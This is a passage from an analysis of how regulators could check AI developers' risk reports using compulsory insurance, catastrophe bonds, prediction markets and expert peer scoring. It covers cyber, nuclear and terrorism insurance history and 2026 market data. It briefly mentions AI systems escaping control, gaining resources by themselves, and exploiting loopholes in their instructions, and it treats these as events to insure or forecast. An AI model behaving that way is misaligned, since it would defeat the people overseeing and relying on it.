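Trout's article compares two laws. The first makes many companies buy about $100 million of cover for all sorts of AI harm and lets insurers add exclusions. Trout expects insurers to exclude catastrophes wherever they can, put little work into estimating the remaining risks, and learn the right price from claims. The second law applies only to the few developers at the frontier. They must buy at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a strong credit rating. The policy must cover named catastrophic risks, including biological weapons and the failure of critical infrastructure. Since the insurer could not safely wait to learn from claims, it would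 have to study how a disaster might happen.

The second law also bars pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have them. Trout objects that a captive is too close to its parent to restrain it. A captive's premium would also be useless as a second estimate, because the developer would be setting it.

Trout doubts that ordinary insurers would sell much more than $500 million of this cover to one developer. He would encourage developers to form a mutual, which is a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurers to offer cover jointly. He prefers the mutual because its members know the technology, share the savings from safer practices and can put pressure on one another.

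A mutual might be better at comparing developers than at judging the risk they all share. Each member wants the others to pay their full share, so none would let a reckless rival pay too little. But they would all benefit if the public thought AI was safer than it is, and they would own the body that published the estimate. As the only insurer, the mutual would also have no competitor to undercut it if it charged too much. Compulsory cover from outside insurers would probably cost more, but a regulator might have better reason to trust its premiums.

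### Leaving the penalty uninsured

Compulsory insurance can interfere with the fee-and-liability scheme. Suppose the developer could insure the extra liability that depends on its declaration. If the insurer puts the risk at q, the premium is q × (1 + loading) times that liability, and the developer chooses the declaration r that minimises

λr + q(1 + loading)λ ln(1/r).

The developer does best by declaring a risk of r = q(1 + loading), where q is the insurer's estimate of the risk and loading is the insurer's markup over expected losses. If the insurer's estimate were 5% and the loading 100%, the developer would declare 10% whether it privately believed the risk was 1% or 20%. The regulator would therefore see both a declaration and a premium based on the insurer's estimate, and neither would reveal the developer's own.

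If the policy covered half of the extra liability, the developer would declare the average of its private estimate and the insurer's loaded one. A developer that believed the risk was 1% would declare 5.5% if the insurer's loaded estimate were 10%. The regulator should therefore let insurance cover victims' ordinary compensation but not the penalty, which a bond can secure instead. Some American states forbid insurance against punitive damages for a similar reason.

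Letting the insurer see the developer's declaration can also give the developer more reason to understate its risk. On a $1 billion policy with a loading of 100%, each percentage point by which the developer lowers the insurer's risk estimate saves the developer $20 million. If the insurer relied on the declared figure, the hypothetical developer's gain from understating its risk would rise from $10 million to $30 million per percentage point. The developer and the insurer should submit their estimates separately, and neither should see the other's first. The law would have to allow this explicitly, since an insurer might otherwise refuse a claim because the developer had withheld its own forecast.

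### The disappointment of cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand insurance against hacking. Many people hoped that insurers would learn which security measures worked and offer discounts to companies that used them. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the market grew but did little to improve security.

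Cyber insurers mostly used long questionnaires to assess customers' security. A company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data, even if it did so badly, or that staff logged in with a second code, even if some old accounts didn't require one. Insurers found it so hard to judge real security that most of them based premiums on a customer's revenue and industry, so a company that spent more on protection had little reason to expect a lower premium.

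Insurers also had poor data. Companies hid many attacks, and attackers changed their methods. Some insurers may have avoided collecting details about claims, in case people suing their customers obtained the records. Schwarcz and Wolff say a surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took the industry by surprise. They expect AI insurers to have the same problems, because AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary computer networks and change faster. They would rather have governments require audits and incident reports now.

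Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that crude prices are still useful. If premiums rise with a company's size and the number of people using its models, a developer pays more as it expands, which discourages it from racing ahead. Cyber insurers have also improved. Many now scan customers' systems continuously, and they have agreed on some basic requirements. AI insurers could hire people to attack a model and see how it fails, which costs far less than a realistic test on a nuclear reactor.

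The reply may be right about how quickly companies expand, but that doesn't make the premium a reliable check on one developer's report. Suppose two developers have the same revenue, and their true risks are 1% and 9%. An insurer that prices by revenue charges both as if the risk were 5%. If the second developer declares 5%, its report matches its premium and the regulator sees nothing wrong. If the first honestly declares 1%, it appears to be understating its risk. The average is correct, so premiums could still help a regulator detect that the industry as a whole is understating its risk.

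Trout and his critics also disagree about what caused the ransomware losses. He blames the COVID-19 pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, and notes that prices and claims later returned to normal. Schwarcz and Wolff say the surge began in 2019, before COVID-19, which suggests the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

### How insurers priced other disasters

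Trout studied four risks to find out whether insurers can price catastrophes. He concludes that insurers price a risk fairly well when they know they are covering it, even if they have little data, and badly when they have never considered it.

| Risk | Did insurers knowingly price it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | Yes, from 1957 | A profitable business, with low limits |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, with many exclusions | Claims were 32.4% of premiums in 2017, despite about $3 billion of insured losses from the NotPetya attack |
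| Pandemic deaths | Yes, in life insurance | Life insurers came through COVID-19 fairly well |
| Pandemic lockdowns | No, and many thought their policies excluded them | Heavy losses on cover for interrupted business |
| Terrorism before September 2001 | No, most commercial policies included it at no extra charge | $32.5 billion of insured losses, after which many insurers withdrew |

Terrorism insurance shows that a premium can be a very poor estimate of risk. A regulator who estimated the probability of an attack from the price of terrorism cover in August 2001 would have arrived at zero. After the September 11 attacks, the price per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. The danger can't have changed that much in a few weeks. The price rose because insurers had become aware of the danger and had lost much of the capital they needed to cover it.

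Profits are weaker evidence of accurate pricing than Trout's summary suggests. An insurer that has excluded the worst attacks will make money whether or not it understands them. Even without exclusions, an insurer that overlooked a rare danger could profit for years, like the fund manager who secretly sold options. The life insurers' experience is stronger evidence, because the pandemic they had planned for occurred.

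The best evidence comes from a 1981 study that inferred risk from the price of nuclear insurance. It found that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in 400 years of operation. The latest government study at the time, published in 1975, had estimated once in 20,000 years. Trout cites a 1992 analysis of real accidents which showed that the insurers' estimate was closer to the actual rate.

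If half of the premium was loading, the insurers expected an accident only about once in 800 years, which is still 25 times the government's estimated rate. The researchers also published two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the prices may already have reflected it. Even so, the insurers, who had money at stake, gave a higher and better estimate than the official experts.

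### What the nuclear scheme prices

Much of the work on AI insurance takes American nuclear accident law as its model. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 channels liability, meaning that the plant operator's cover pays claims even if a supplier caused the accident. The money for these claims now comes in two layers.

1. Each site carries $500 million of insurance, a requirement in force since January 2024. It comes from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool in which insurers share the risk.
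2. If the damage exceeds that, the operator of every large reactor in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor, in instalments of about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors, this raises almost $16 billion.

Liability stops at the total, a little over $16 billion, and Congress would decide what to do about any further damage. Insurers charge a premium only for the first layer, which is about 3% of the money. Operators pay for the second layer only after an accident, so it produces no estimate.

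The insurers haven't become much bolder with experience. The pool's limit was $60 million in 1957, roughly $700 million in today's money, and has since shrunk in real terms. In the pool's favour, Trout notes that members now keep more of the risk instead of passing it to other insurers, which suggests they have become more confident within the limit.

Nuclear insurers distinguish safer plants from riskier ones, which cyber insurers mostly failed to do with their customers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges to the premiums of those that score badly. Its scores agree reasonably well with government inspection reports and with a safety index that the industry normally keeps private. The pool insures only a few dozen similar sites and has no competitor for this cover. Frontier AI also has few companies to inspect, but a developer may replace its best model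 within months, while a reactor stays much the same for decades.

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, would copy most of this scheme for AI, including the cap. He argues that a cap keeps premiums affordable, and that raising it far above something like $200 billion would not make developers more careful. He also describes how operators police one another through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When a power company once ignored its warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the government regulator, and the company's two most senior executives lost their jobs. An AI mutual would need similar powers, and members willing to use them against a rival worth a trillion dollars.

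### The market in late 2026

Cover on this scale does not yet exist for AI. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. The head of Testudo, a specialist insurer, said that the biggest developers would gladly buy billions of dollars of cover but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a think-tank paper, puts most specialist limits at $25 million to $50 million and OpenAI's total cover at a reported $300 million or so. OpenAI's cover is less than a sixth of what Trout's mandate would require, and 1% of the $30 billion that the invented developer would owe after honestly declaring 5%.

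Developers are already paying claims themselves. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying part of its $1.5 billion settlement with its own money, though outsiders don't know how much.

Ordinary business insurers are pulling back from covering AI damage. State regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 report by The Information that CSIS cites. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* counts 2,369 generative AI exclusions filed for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026. Many insurers have only secured the option to use these exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers it will advise clients to go elsewhere if they use them.

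A regulator can learn little from either trend. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover is "silent", meaning that their policies neither mention nor exclude it, so no part of the premium is a price for AI risk. An exclusion shows that an insurer didn't want the risk at the usual price, but not whether it thought the probability of a loss was high or had no idea what it was.

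Anthropic warns in its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review, that the insurance industry as a whole may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to insure against a catastrophic AI incident. The company has a legal reason to list every risk, but the market's low coverage limits support its warning about capacity.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more hopeful forecast. Its contributors include staff of insurers, AI companies and the research group GovAI. It argues that by 2030 a business could buy billions of dollars of cover for AI agents if insurers shared incident data, agreed on safety standards and tested systems themselves. That cover would mainly protect companies that build or use agents. For now, the paper recommends that insurers exclude losses from failures at the developers of the underlying models, because three developers supply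 more than 80% of deployments and one fault could bring thousands of claims at once. It estimates that private insurers could bear a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, but almost none of the losses above that.

A regulator who required insurance now would probably have to start with a few hundred million dollars of cover per developer. That would be enough to price a precursor event such as a break-in, and perhaps the lower end of a payable incident.

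### Whose estimate is it?

An insurer that prices a policy from the developer's own test results is putting money behind the developer's estimate without making its own. If the tests miss a danger, the insurer will miss it too. For example, an insurer relying on Anthropic's records would have missed the gap in Anthropic's bioweapons filters. By the formula for pooling developers' records, two estimates with a correlation of 0.8 provide only about as much information as 1.1 independent ones.

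A developer can also deliberately mislead its insurer. Insurers usually protect themselves by refusing to pay a customer that lied, but this may not deter a developer that only bought the policy because it had to. Suppose the invented developer hides a test result to persuade the insurer that the risk is 2% instead of 5%. With $1 billion of cover and a loading of 100%, the lie saves $60 million in premiums. Even if the insurer always discovered the lie after an incident and refused to pay, the developer would lose only a 5% chance of $1 billion, or $50 million on average. The cover would be worth more than that to a cautious company, and less to one that couldn't pay the damages anyway. Refusing to pay would also leave the victims without compensation.

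Insurance can discourage people from writing down bad news. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, suggested that an insurer might in some cases deny executives cover against personal liability because a safety problem had been reported internally. He saw this as a way to strengthen the industry's voluntary agreement on safety controls, but an executive might respond by asking staff not to report problems in writing.

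Some evidence suggests that insurers are already too trusting. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

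An insurer can still form its own view if it has enough access. It could choose the outside testers, run tests the developer hasn't seen and inspect raw logs instead of summaries. The nuclear pool similarly sends in its own engineers. A regulator should therefore ask for a list of the evidence behind each premium and ignore the premium if nearly all the evidence came from the developer. Collecting sealed quotes from several insurers would also help, although the quotes would be no more independent if every insurer relied on the same file.

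### Asking insurers how large the loss would be

Every year since 2016, the US Treasury has described a hypothetical terrorist attack in detail and asked each insurer to work out what it would have to pay. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose doing the same for AI.

In the 2026 exercise, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia at about the same time as malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that cloud services return within a week. Insurers report their losses in six categories, and an outside firm combines the answers so that the Treasury doesn't see individual companies' figures. Answering has been compulsory since 2017 for all but the smallest insurers, and at least 90% respond. In one modelled attack on nuclear plants, the total loss exceeded $240 billion.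 The whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

An AI version of the exercise would show the size of the loss, which a capped premium doesn't reveal. Insurers could estimate it from what they know about their customers' buildings, staff and computer systems, without the developer's data. Trout also supports such exercises, because insurers have coped much better with disasters they had already imagined.

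The exercise doesn't include an estimate of how likely the attack is, so it can't be used to check a developer's declared probability. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting discipline to reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes. This seems doubtful, because insurers in the exercise take the scenario as given and lose nothing if their estimate is wrong.

The Treasury would also have to change its questions for AI. American insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover, so their own losses are a rough guide to the damage from an attack. Nothing requires them to cover AI, and if they used all the exclusions they have filed, they could truthfully report a loss close to zero for an AI disaster that ruined thousands of companies. The Treasury would therefore have to ask for the total damage, including uninsured losses.

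## Using catastrophe bonds and prediction markets as an outside check

Insurers that can't bear a large loss alone often pass part of it to investors by selling a *catastrophe bond*. The buyers earn high interest, but lose some or all of their money if a stated disaster happens. Like an insurer's premium, the return they demand could give a regulator an outside estimate of the risk. Prices in a prediction market, where people bet on whether an event will happen, could do the same.

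### How a catastrophe bond works

Insurers have used catastrophe bonds since the 1990s, mostly for hurricanes and earthquakes. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed near-miss damages, suggest that AI developers issue such bonds too.

1. The developer sets up a separate company that exists only to hold the bond's money.
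2. Investors buy the bond, and this company puts their money into safe assets such as government bonds.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined event (the trigger) occurs, the company releases some or all of the money to pay for the damage.
5. If the bond reaches its end date without a trigger, the investors get their money back.

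As with a posted bond, the money is in place before the disaster. Reti and Weil consider three kinds of trigger.

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Matches the developer's actual liability | Victims and investors may wait years |
| A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources by itself | Pays quickly | It is hard to choose a measurement that reliably indicates a catastrophe |
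| AI losses across the whole industry pass a set sum | Avoids disputes over which company was responsible | Spreads the cost of one developer's failure over all of them |

A trigger based on a measurable event can fail to pay out after a disaster. Jamaica's $150 million hurricane bond paid nothing after Hurricane Beryl in 2024 because the storm's air pressure had not fallen far enough, though it paid in full after Hurricane Melissa in 2025. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for example by locking the money away when a measurable failure occurs and paying it out once a court confirms liability. The industry-wide trigger would be the least useful for checking one developer's report, because investors would be pricing all developers' risk together.

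### Reading a coupon

Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average. Investors would want a much higher return than that, because the estimate might be wrong and they could lose everything at once. The coupon therefore adds the expected loss multiplied by a "risk multiple" of 4 to 6:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%.

A regulator who took a 12% coupon for a 12% chance of disaster would overstate the assumed loss sixfold.

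To calculate the expected loss from the coupon, the regulator needs to know the multiple, and nobody has observed one for AI. Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly understood risks. Under this formula, a 12% coupon implies an expected loss of 4% if the multiple is 2, and 1.7% if it is 6. The regulator also has to check which definition of the multiple a seller is using, because bond traders usually define it as the whole coupon divided by the expected loss.

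Comparing two developers' coupons avoids some of this uncertainty, but the multiple tends to be larger for rarer losses. In 2005 the finance researchers John Hull, Mirela Predescu and Alan White compared companies' default rates with the rates implied by their bond prices. About 0.13% of A-rated companies defaulted each year, while prices implied about 1.3%. For B-rated companies, the actual rate was about 7.5% and the implied rate about 9%. The B-rated companies were nearly 60 times as likely to default as the A-rated ones, but bond prices implied they were only about seven times as likely.

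In the proposal, each developer's coupon would also include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of its safety practices. This gives developers a reason to improve their score, but the surcharge reflects the assessors' opinion, not the investors'. A regulator can infer the investors' opinion from the bond's resale price. Suppose a bond with one year left pays 12%, but investors now want a 20% return for bearing the risk. They would pay only about $93 for each $100 of face value.

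The market would start small. If five large developers each paid about $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think this could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, which is still far below the hypothetical developer's $30 billion liability.

### Bonds with triggers written by the developer

The AI risk bond, a rival design from 2026, lets each developer write its own trigger. Its designers argue that nobody can list in advance every way an AI system might go wrong, so the developer should define the bad outcome and investors should judge the definition. They set aside the question of whether AI could destroy humanity and take their examples from current systems, such as a model that exploits loopholes in its instructions or keeps giving confident but false answers.

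They model an investor who puts all her capital into either a safe asset, which returns r for each dollar, or the bond. The bond returns R for each dollar, or nothing if the trigger occurs. If π is the chance of the trigger and a measures how much she dislikes risk, she is indifferent between the two when

(1 − π)(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar).

Suppose the safe asset earns 4%, the trigger has a 5% chance and a is 1. The investor then needs a yield of about 14% to buy the bond, although one who didn't mind risk would accept 9.5%. If a is 3, no yield would persuade the investor. Real investors would put only a small part of their money into one bond, so they should be easier to persuade. Even so, the example casts some doubt on Reti and Weil's suggestion that a bond that fails to sell would signal a higher risk than people had assumed, because investors might just be cautious or confused by the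 trigger.

The proposal for AI risk bonds predicts that investors will demand a higher yield if a trigger is too narrow, but its own formula implies the opposite. A narrower trigger lowers π, so investors are less likely to lose their money and will accept a lower yield. A developer could therefore make itself look safe by writing a trigger that almost nothing would meet. A regulator who wants to compare yields should write one trigger and require every developer to use it.

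### From a market price to a probability

Prediction markets can cover precursor events as well as the large losses that suit catastrophe bonds. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the hypothetical developer's agents have a 20% chance of breaking into another company's systems will buy the contract below 20 cents and sell it above that. If the price stabilizes at 20 cents, people usually read it as a 20% chance.

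A prediction market has separate prices for buyers and sellers. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered a bet that the company would be worth less than $1.25 trillion. "Yes" cost 2.4 cents and "no" cost 99.4 cents. Buying "no" at that price is equivalent to selling "yes" for 0.6 cents. The site displayed 1.5%, the midpoint between 0.6 and 2.4, but a regulator could defend any probability in that range.

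To check a developer's report, the regulator would open a prediction-market contract with the same wording, deadline and settlement rule it uses to score the developer. It would then compare the report with the contract's average price over, say, the month before the developer filed. If the developer reported 5% while the contract traded at 20 cents, the regulator should ask for evidence before drawing conclusions, because the developer might know that its safeguards are better than outsiders think.

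A small gap between a developer's reported risk and the market price means little, because honest forecasts can differ by a few percentage points. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* (2026) compared estimates of the chance that 2026 would be the hottest year on record. Polymarket's price implied 34%, Kalshi's implied 32%, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projections gave 28%. But if a developer's reports stayed well below the market price year after year, and the market's forecasts scored better, the regulator would have good grounds to suspect the developer of deliberately understating the risk.

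### Subsidising the market

Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh argue in *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* that useful AI contracts won't attract enough trading unless someone pays for it. People trade either to profit from what they know or to protect themselves against a loss. Too few firms want protection against AI's effects on jobs, and well-informed traders stay away from a market where they can't trade much without moving the price. A sponsor could get trading started by offering to both buy and sell the contracts, or by paying people who post competitive prices.

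Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, which they cite, shows what a subsidy buys. The sponsor funds an automatic trader that is always willing to buy or sell. Anyone who moves the price from q to r receives

b ln(r/q) if the event happens, and b ln[(1 − r)/(1 − q)] if it doesn't,

where b is the size of the subsidy and a negative amount is a payment to the sponsor. This is the logarithmic scoring rule again, applied to each trader's improvement on the previous price. With b at $1 million, a trader who moves the price from 5% to 20% gains about $1.39 million if the break-in happens and loses about $172,000 if it doesn't. If 20% is correct, she expects to make about $140,000, which would pay for some research. The sponsor can lose at most about $3 million if the price starts at 5%.

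Fradkin, Jabarian and Koh focus mainly on forecasts of jobs, wages and AI capabilities. They say a good contract needs an outcome that anyone can check, a data source that will last, an outcome too large for a trader to influence, and enough public interest. A contract on break-ins would do badly on two of these criteria. They reject data that depend on a single company's voluntary disclosure, which is how the public learned about most of the break-ins of 2026. One person might also be able to cause a break-in.

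They hope that AI companies, other large technology firms and donors will act as sponsors, but admit that nobody knows how large a subsidy would have to be. The regulator would be a better sponsor for a check on developers' honesty, because whoever pays can influence which questions people trade on.

### What people trade on now

Prediction markets have grown large. Katten and NERA's *Trading On Tomorrow* (2026) reports weekly trading of $4 billion on one leading American exchange by May 2026, and $1.6 billion on another major platform. Very little of this trading concerns harm from AI, and the contracts closest to the kind of incident that would trigger a payout use play money. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, on whether an AI would escape control and cause more than $100 million of damage in 2026, stood at 25% in May, with 26 traders. Manifold's *Will AI be directly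 responsible for causing an accident*, on an accident with 500 deaths by 2028, stood at 21% in December 2025, with six traders.

The real-money contracts mostly concern business. Struct's *AI bubble burst by...?* reports that 5,083 traders had exchanged about $2 million by May on whether the AI industry would suffer a downturn, defined partly by falls in technology shares. The price for a downturn by the end of the year was 6% in October, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026). Webster's *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market* (2026) reports that contracts on AI's wider effects on people and businesses went on sale in August. A real-money contract on damage caused by AI may exist, but none is prominent.

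An analysis in Asterisk (2026), by a former chief technology officer of the forecasting site Metaculus, covers thousands of potentially useful contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026. Among contracts that lasted at least 90 days, as a yearly contract on a precursor would, those with more trading were more accurate. For shorter contracts, the analysis found no significant link between trading and accuracy.

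Kalshi's early contracts on COVID-19 suggest that prediction markets may give little warning of new risks. The contracts attracted an average of only $8,000 each, and a week before the Omicron variant arrived, traders gave German cases a 3% chance of reaching a level that they then exceeded. That miss alone could be chance, but Asterisk reports several other large ones. It also finds that traders follow risks already in the news and rarely detect new ones. A contract on AI break-ins would probably have attracted far more trading after the Hugging Face attack than before it.

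### Prices near zero

Low prices are unreliable even if traders know the true probability. Suppose a one-year contract pays $1, its event has a 1% chance, and traders could earn 4% on their money elsewhere. Someone who buys "no" at 96 cents expects to get back 99 cents, a return of only about 3%. Traders can expect to beat 4% by buying "no" only if "yes" costs more than about 4.8 cents, and by buying "yes" only if it costs less than about 0.96 cents. Any price in between could persist, although the top of that range is five times the bottom.

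For an event with a 20% chance, the range is only about 19 to 23 cents, which is another reason to use markets to forecast precursors rather than rare disasters. An exchange can remove most of the distortion by paying interest on traders' tied-up money, as Kalshi has done. Fees still matter, because a half-cent fee is 2.5% of the price of a 20-cent contract but 50% of the price of a 1-cent contract.

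Many people also overpay for long shots. The economists Constantin Bürgi, Wanying Deng and Karl Whelan found that buyers of Kalshi contracts priced below 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average. If AI contracts were overpriced to the same degree, a price of 5 cents would indicate a risk of about 2%, and a developer that honestly reported 2% would appear to be understating the risk.

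### Traders with inside knowledge

Some of the best-informed traders have been insiders. According to The Nation's *How Prediction Markets Are Taking Control of Everything*, one Polymarket account made a $400,000 profit on a bet of about $33,000 when American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. In the 24 hours before the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February, traders placed more than 300 bets of at least $1,000. In *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets*, Landymore (2026) describes such trading as broadcasting military secrets to the world.

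Insiders who bet in a prediction market can leak secrets through its prices, which could harm an army but help an AI regulator. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in at least six weeks before the public did. If an employee had bet on a break-in during those weeks, the price might have alerted the regulator. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Mantic Monday* that insider trading is bad for other traders but should only make prices more accurate.

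Insider trading probably makes the price more accurate at the moment the insider trades, but it is less clear that it improves the market as a whole. Other traders lose money to insiders, so they may leave or offer worse prices, and the regulator then learns less from the contract when no insider is trading. An employee who has bet on a break-in also profits most if nobody else finds out too soon, which gives her a reason not to warn her colleagues. Developers are also unlikely to tolerate insider trading. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets, according to Asterisk. Paying whistle-blowers directly would get the information to the regulator without these side effects.

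### Developers that trade to support their own reports

A developer that reports 5% when it believes 20% would like the market price to be 5% too. In the subsidised market described above, it could push the price down from 20% to 5% at an expected cost of about $140,000. If the regulator set its restrictions by the market price, the 15-point drop would be worth $150 million to the developer. Other traders could profit by pushing the price back up, but the developer could push it down about 1,000 times before its expected costs exceeded $150 million.

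Experiments on manipulation give mixed results. In 2006 Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter ran laboratory markets in which traders held clues about an asset's value, and paid some of them a bonus for a higher price. Those traders offered more, but the others adjusted for this, and prices remained about as accurate as without the bonus. In later experiments by Cary Deck, Shengle Lin and Porter, manipulators who had plenty of money and cared only about the price destroyed the market's ability to pool information and misled people who relied on the market for their forecasts.

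The study closest to today's AI contracts is a field experiment in which Itzhak Rasooly and Roberto Rozzi placed bets to shift prices in 817 markets on Manifold. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later, and markets with more traders were harder to manipulate. A developer would have far more money than the traders in any of these studies. Its effect on prices would also be harder to correct, because other traders couldn't tell whether it was selling to mislead them or because it knew its safeguards were good.

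The regulator should therefore ban developers, their staff and their major investors from trading on their own risks, although they can get around this by trading through friends or anonymous accounts. Averaging the price over a month also makes manipulation more expensive. The most effective protection is to treat a gap between the risk implied by the price and the risk the developer reports only as a reason to investigate, because a developer gains much less from moving the price if that doesn't automatically change its restrictions or fees.

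### Traders who cause the event or change the ruling

Someone who has bet on a break-in could try to cause one, for example by leaving a poorly protected system where an AI agent is likely to find it. Kalshi faced the same objection in July 2026, when it won approval for contracts on flight cancellations and critics warned that bettors might try to shut down an airport. Fortune's *Kalshi tiptoes back into canceled flight markets with JFK airport wager* (2026) describes how the company shelved the plan, then offered a narrower contract that would pay only if more than half of the flights into one New York airport were cancelled on two particular days.

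Large events are harder to cause, but a regulator needs precursors small enough to happen often. Limiting how much each person can bet may work better. If nobody could win more than $10,000, few people would risk prison to stage a break-in, though the limit would also reduce the reward for honest research.

Bettors may find it easier to change the official account of an event than the event itself. The Nation reports that Polymarket users pressed Emanuel Fabian, an Israeli journalist, to rewrite his report of an Iranian missile strike because the report would settle their bets. One of them, who had staked $900,000, threatened his life. People who decide whether an AI break-in happened could face similar pressure, so the regulator might have to keep their names secret.

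Traders also have to guess how an exchange will interpret its own rules. According to Fanpage.it's *Polymarket ha fatto arrabbiare chi ha scommesso sull'arrivo di Claude Mythos*, people had traded nearly $3 million on when Anthropic would release its Mythos model. When the company released Fable, a more limited model from the same family, the market's operators added that any model Anthropic described as "Mythos-class" would count, which angered people who had bet on other dates.

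Some exchanges withdraw contracts on disasters. 404 Media's *Polymarket Pulls Bet on Nuclear Detonation in 2026* reports that Polymarket removed one within hours, after close to $1 million of trading. After air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Kalshi cancelled its bets on when he would leave office, saying it did not allow betting on death. If traders expect a refund after a fatal AI disaster, they will pay less for "yes", and the price will understate the risk.

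### What a dollar is worth after a disaster

Even if the exchange pays, the winnings may be worth more or less to a trader than the same sum in an ordinary year. Let m be the value of a dollar after the event compared with a dollar if it doesn't happen. A trader who believes the probability is p will buy until the price reaches

pm / (pm + 1 − p).

This has the same form as the developer's best report when the regulator can collect a penalty only some of the time. For an event with a 5% chance, it gives these prices.

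| Value of a dollar after the event | Price of a $1 contract |
|---|---|
| Twice the usual value | 9.5 cents |
| The usual value | 5 cents |
| Half the usual value | 2.6 cents |
| A tenth of the usual value | 0.5 cents |
| Nothing | 0 cents |

A payable incident could well belong in the top row. If AI shares crashed and traders lost half of their wealth, each remaining dollar would matter more to them, so they would pay extra beforehand for a contract that paid out then. AI catastrophe bonds would have the same problem, because their buyers would lose money when their other investments were also falling. Investors like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes rarely cause a crash. Reti and Weil suggest that buyers of AI bonds could protect themselves by also betting against technology shares. Investors would want a higher coupon to cover the cost of that protection, and a regulator could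 mistake the increase for a higher risk of disaster.

An unpayable catastrophe belongs in the bottom row, so its price would be close to zero whatever traders believed. Reti and Weil expect their bonds to reduce the risk of human extinction as well. This could happen if developers became safer to avoid the surcharge. But the coupon would include almost nothing for extinction itself, because investors, like a developer that has paid a deposit, would have nothing extra to lose if everyone died.

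## Obtaining estimates when no outcome will settle them

Investors who expect a catastrophe to make their winnings worthless have no reason to price its risk accurately. A regulator that wants an estimate of that risk has to pay for it now, without waiting to see whether the estimate was right. Peer scoring does this by paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's.

Paying experts for agreeing with the majority doesn't work, because an expert who privately puts the risk at 5% but expects most of her colleagues to say 0.1% would earn more by saying 0.1% too. Economists have proposed at least three solutions.

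### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Drazen Prelec, a professor of management at MIT, published the Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004. Each respondent answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of respondents will choose each answer. Every answer then receives an information score:

ln(actual share choosing the answer / average predicted share),

where the average is a geometric mean. The score is positive if an answer turns out to be more common than people predicted.

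Suppose a regulator asks 100 experts how likely the hypothetical developer's next model is to cause, within a year, a catastrophe too large for the developer to pay for. The experts choose from three answers.

| Answer | Experts choosing it | Their predicted shares for 0.1%, 1% and 5% | Average predicted share for this answer | Information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 65%, 25%, 10% | 56.1% | −0.12 |
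| 1% | 35 | 50%, 40%, 10% | 30.3% | 0.14 |
| 5% | 15 | 45%, 30%, 25% | 11.5% | 0.27 |

The rarest answer scores best because the experts expected it to be even rarer. An expert who believes the risk is 0.1% could not have foreseen this. If her predictions were right, answering 0.1% would score about 0.10, answering 1% would score −0.14, and answering 5% would score −0.09. By the same calculation, experts in the other two groups would also expect to score best by answering honestly.

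This works because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. In the table, each group predicts a larger share for its own answer than the other groups do. A respondent who knows this expects the average prediction to underestimate how many people share her view, so she expects her honest answer to be surprisingly common.

The full method also scores the predictions with a logarithmic rule. In this example, that lowers each expert's score by 0.01 to 0.05 points, and the 100 scores then add up to zero.

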